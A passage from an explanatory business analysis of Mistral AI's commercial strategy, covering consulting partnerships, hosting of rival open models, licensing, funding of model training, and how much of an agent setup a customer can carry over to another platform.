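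It is also expensive. If a large customer needs four engineers for six months, 125 customers need 250 years of engineers' work. That is a full year's work for a quarter of the 1,000 people Mistral employed in May. A software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no extra cost, but to double its customers, Mistral would have to hire another 250 engineers.

Both sides therefore benefit if CMA CGM's own teams and partners take over more of the development work. In Mistral's November announcement, the shipping company said this would keep its know-how in-house. Mistral could sell more software for each engineer it sends.

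### What the consultants do

Mistral can also let consulting firms supply the engineers. Accenture has more than 700,000 employees, hundreds of times as many as Mistral. The two companies agreed on a multi-year partnership in February 2026, and Accenture also became a Mistral customer. Accenture now has a business group for this work, and its representative said in November that Studio gives the firm a foundation for systems tailored to each client.

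Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian firm with clients worldwide, called itself one of the first large integrators to invest in Mistral's products. An integrator makes software from different suppliers work with a client's existing systems. For the manufacturer with the disputed haulage invoice, TCS could connect Studio to the accounts and the gate records, write the workflow and train the accountants. The manufacturer would pay TCS for the labour and Mistral for the platform.

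Capgemini does similar work and has bought some of Mistral's future computing power. It could use this capacity itself or include it in what it sells to clients. Either way, it now has a financial reason to bring work to Mistral.

The other firms have weaker ties. Accenture set up a business group with Anthropic in December 2025, so its consultants can recommend Claude to a client as easily as Large 4. A firm that also runs the project will often know the client better than Mistral does, and it can propose a different platform when the contract ends. Consulting firms solve Mistral's shortage of engineers, but they take a large share of the client's spending.

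### Why Mistral hosts its rivals' models

Mistral also sells access to competing models. Its documentation lists three versions of GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Mistral runs them on its own cloud, and customers use them through the same API as Mistral's models.

Mistral may at first have needed a stronger model for agents. In August, its main model for them was Medium 3.5, which scores far below the best open models, and Mistral advertised GLM 5.2 for long tasks and coding. A customer who found Medium 3.5 too weak could switch to GLM 5.2 without leaving Mistral.

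That explanation doesn't cover the models Mistral added later. The October edition of Mistral's *Pricing* added GLM 5.3, more than two weeks after Large 4 entered preview. The DeepSeek model Mistral offers is a version from 17 October. Continuing to add competitors' models after it had a large model of its own suggests that Mistral expects to earn money from running models and managing agents, whoever trained the models.

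Customers who run GLM in Mistral's datacentres also help pay for the GPUs, which cost Mistral nearly as much idle as busy. European customers can use a Chinese model this way without renting servers or sending data to China.

Mistral can favour its own model through pricing. In October, it charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM 5.3, about twice the later price of Large 4. The same payment review would cost about ten cents on GLM if it used the same number of tokens and got a similar cache discount. Customers can still choose GLM where it works better, and Mistral earns money from either model.

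Hosting other companies' models does weaken Mistral's case for training its own. If Mistral hosts GLM, it can earn money from a model that Z.ai paid to train. Mistral would save a lot of money if it stopped training large models. But it would then depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish theirs, and it would have little to offer customers who want a European model.

### What the licence protects

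A rival host that wanted to treat Large 4 as Mistral treats GLM would need Mistral's permission, which supports the fourth premise.

Such a rule did not stop Amazon from competing with MongoDB, a US database company that gave its database away and sold hosting and support. In October 2018, MongoDB changed its licence to require anyone who sold the database as a service to publish the software behind the entire service. Three months later, Amazon launched its own database that worked with programs written for MongoDB.

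The licence stopped Amazon from using MongoDB's newer code, but not from competing. MongoDB's annual revenue still grew from $267 million in the financial year of the licence change to about $2 billion six years later, largely because customers wanted the company's own hosted version.

Mistral is in a harder position because Amazon had to build its substitute, whereas hosts that can't sell Large 4 can already download several Chinese models of similar quality. The licence protects Mistral from competition over Large 4 itself, but Mistral can't charge much more for it without risking many customers switching to those models.

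### Paying for the next model

The fifth premise has the least evidence behind it. Mistral said in its September announcement that the new funding will expand its research and its capacity to train powerful models, so for now investors are paying for at least part of the next model. Mistral hasn't published a profit figure alongside its revenue, so outsiders can't tell how much its customers contribute.

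If Mistral earned €1 billion a year and had half of it left after paying for staff and servers, it would need eight years to cover the €4 billion datacentre programme. To finance itself, the company would need its revenue to keep growing quickly and enough datacentre customers to pay for the chips.

Agents use so many tokens that they could increase Mistral's revenue from inference, provided prices fall more slowly than usage rises. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, called them "extremely token-hungry" in May and said this was bringing back small, efficient models. A company that once asked a model 1,000 questions a day may soon run 1,000 agents that each make dozens of calls.

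Supporters of open models often cite Red Hat, which built a large business on Linux, a free operating system. Companies paid Red Hat for tested versions, security updates and help when something broke. IBM bought Red Hat for $34 billion in 2019, which shows that a company can earn money from services around software that anyone can copy.

Mistral's costs are very different from Red Hat's. Thousands of programmers outside Red Hat wrote most of Linux, many of them paid by other companies, while Mistral pays for every training run itself. Red Hat could also support one version of its system for ten years, but Mistral was phasing out Large 3 after 11 months. Mistral therefore has to sell enough support, software and computing power to fund a replacement for its main product about once a year.

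### What a customer keeps when it leaves

Mistral says its approach ensures that customers are "never locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability". Suppose the manufacturer has used Studio for two years and wants to move its invoice process elsewhere.

| | Keeps | Has to rebuild or replace |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any weights it has downloaded | A server, or a host with a licence from Mistral |
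| Tools | Its own Python functions and MCP servers | Connectors registered in Studio, with their logins |
| Agent | The text of its instructions and skills | The agent's definition in the SDK, its hooks and its approval rules |
| Workflow | Most of the code inside the activities | Code that uses Mistral's SDK, and runs still in progress |
| Records | Traces it has exported | Sessions that another platform could continue |
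| App | Its source code | Hosting, login, access rules and Mistral's components |

The MCP server for the gate records is probably the easiest part to move, since other agent platforms use the same standard. Traces are also fairly portable, because Studio records them in OpenTelemetry, an open format that many monitoring tools can read. Mistral AI documents how to connect traces and evaluations to these tools. A customer that makes this connection at the start will still have its records after the contract ends.

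Sessions are harder to move. The SDK can replay a session's events, so the manufacturer could save them as a record of what each agent did. But another platform would be unlikely to continue a half-finished session from that record, and it would be equally unlikely to continue a workflow waiting for a signature. The manufacturer would have to start new invoices on the new system and keep Studio running until the old ones were finished.

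Workflows are easier to rebuild because Mistral based them on Temporal, which is open source. A developer could move the invoice process to a Temporal server and keep its general structure, including the activities and the pause for approval, but would need to replace the functions that Mistral added.

Mistral offers a managed index for searching company documents, but its Search Toolkit also works with PostgreSQL, a free database that the manufacturer can run itself. If the manufacturer leaves Mistral, an index in PostgreSQL stays where it is, whereas replacing the managed index would mean processing all the documents again.

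Mistral publishes guides for moving to its API from OpenAI or from a self-hosted Llama model with few code changes. Moving away from Mistral's API should also take few changes, at least for plain requests to a model. An agent with stored sessions, hooks and an app can't be moved as easily in either direction, because the platforms handle these differently.

So the promise holds for the model and the price of inference, since customers can change hosts or models fairly easily, but not for the roadmap. Customers with Agents API code now have to rewrite it, and owning the weights of Large 4 doesn't help them.

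A customer can limit the damage by keeping its business rules out of the SDK. If the manufacturer puts its rule about €200 for each hour of waiting in an ordinary Python function, any later system can call that function. If the rule were in a hook, a developer would have to find, understand and rewrite it.

### Closed models and open frameworks

OpenAI's leading models are closed, but its Agents SDK is open source and can also work with other developers' models. A customer that leaves OpenAI can therefore keep much of its agent code but has to replace the model. Mistral gives away the model instead, so a customer that leaves can keep using it but has to rewrite much of the agent.

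Neither option is clearly better. Replacing a model takes little programming but a lot of testing, because the new one may make different mistakes. Rewriting the agent takes more programming, but the customer can compare the new agent with the old one on the same model and see whether the new code changed the results. The OpenAI customer also gets a much more capable model in the meantime.

LangGraph, an open-source framework from the US company LangChain, lets a customer keep both. It can save an agent's progress after each step, pause for a person's approval and call models from many developers. A bank could run it with Large 4 on its own servers and pay neither Mistral nor LangChain. LangChain earns money from LangSmith, which traces, tests and hosts agents. Mistral charges for some of the same services.

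For a bank with a good platform team, this combination is probably the most serious competitor to Studio, and Large 4's open weights make it possible. The team would have to assemble the login system, app hosting, password storage and access rules, and maintain them for years. A bank with three developers would probably be better off paying for Studio.
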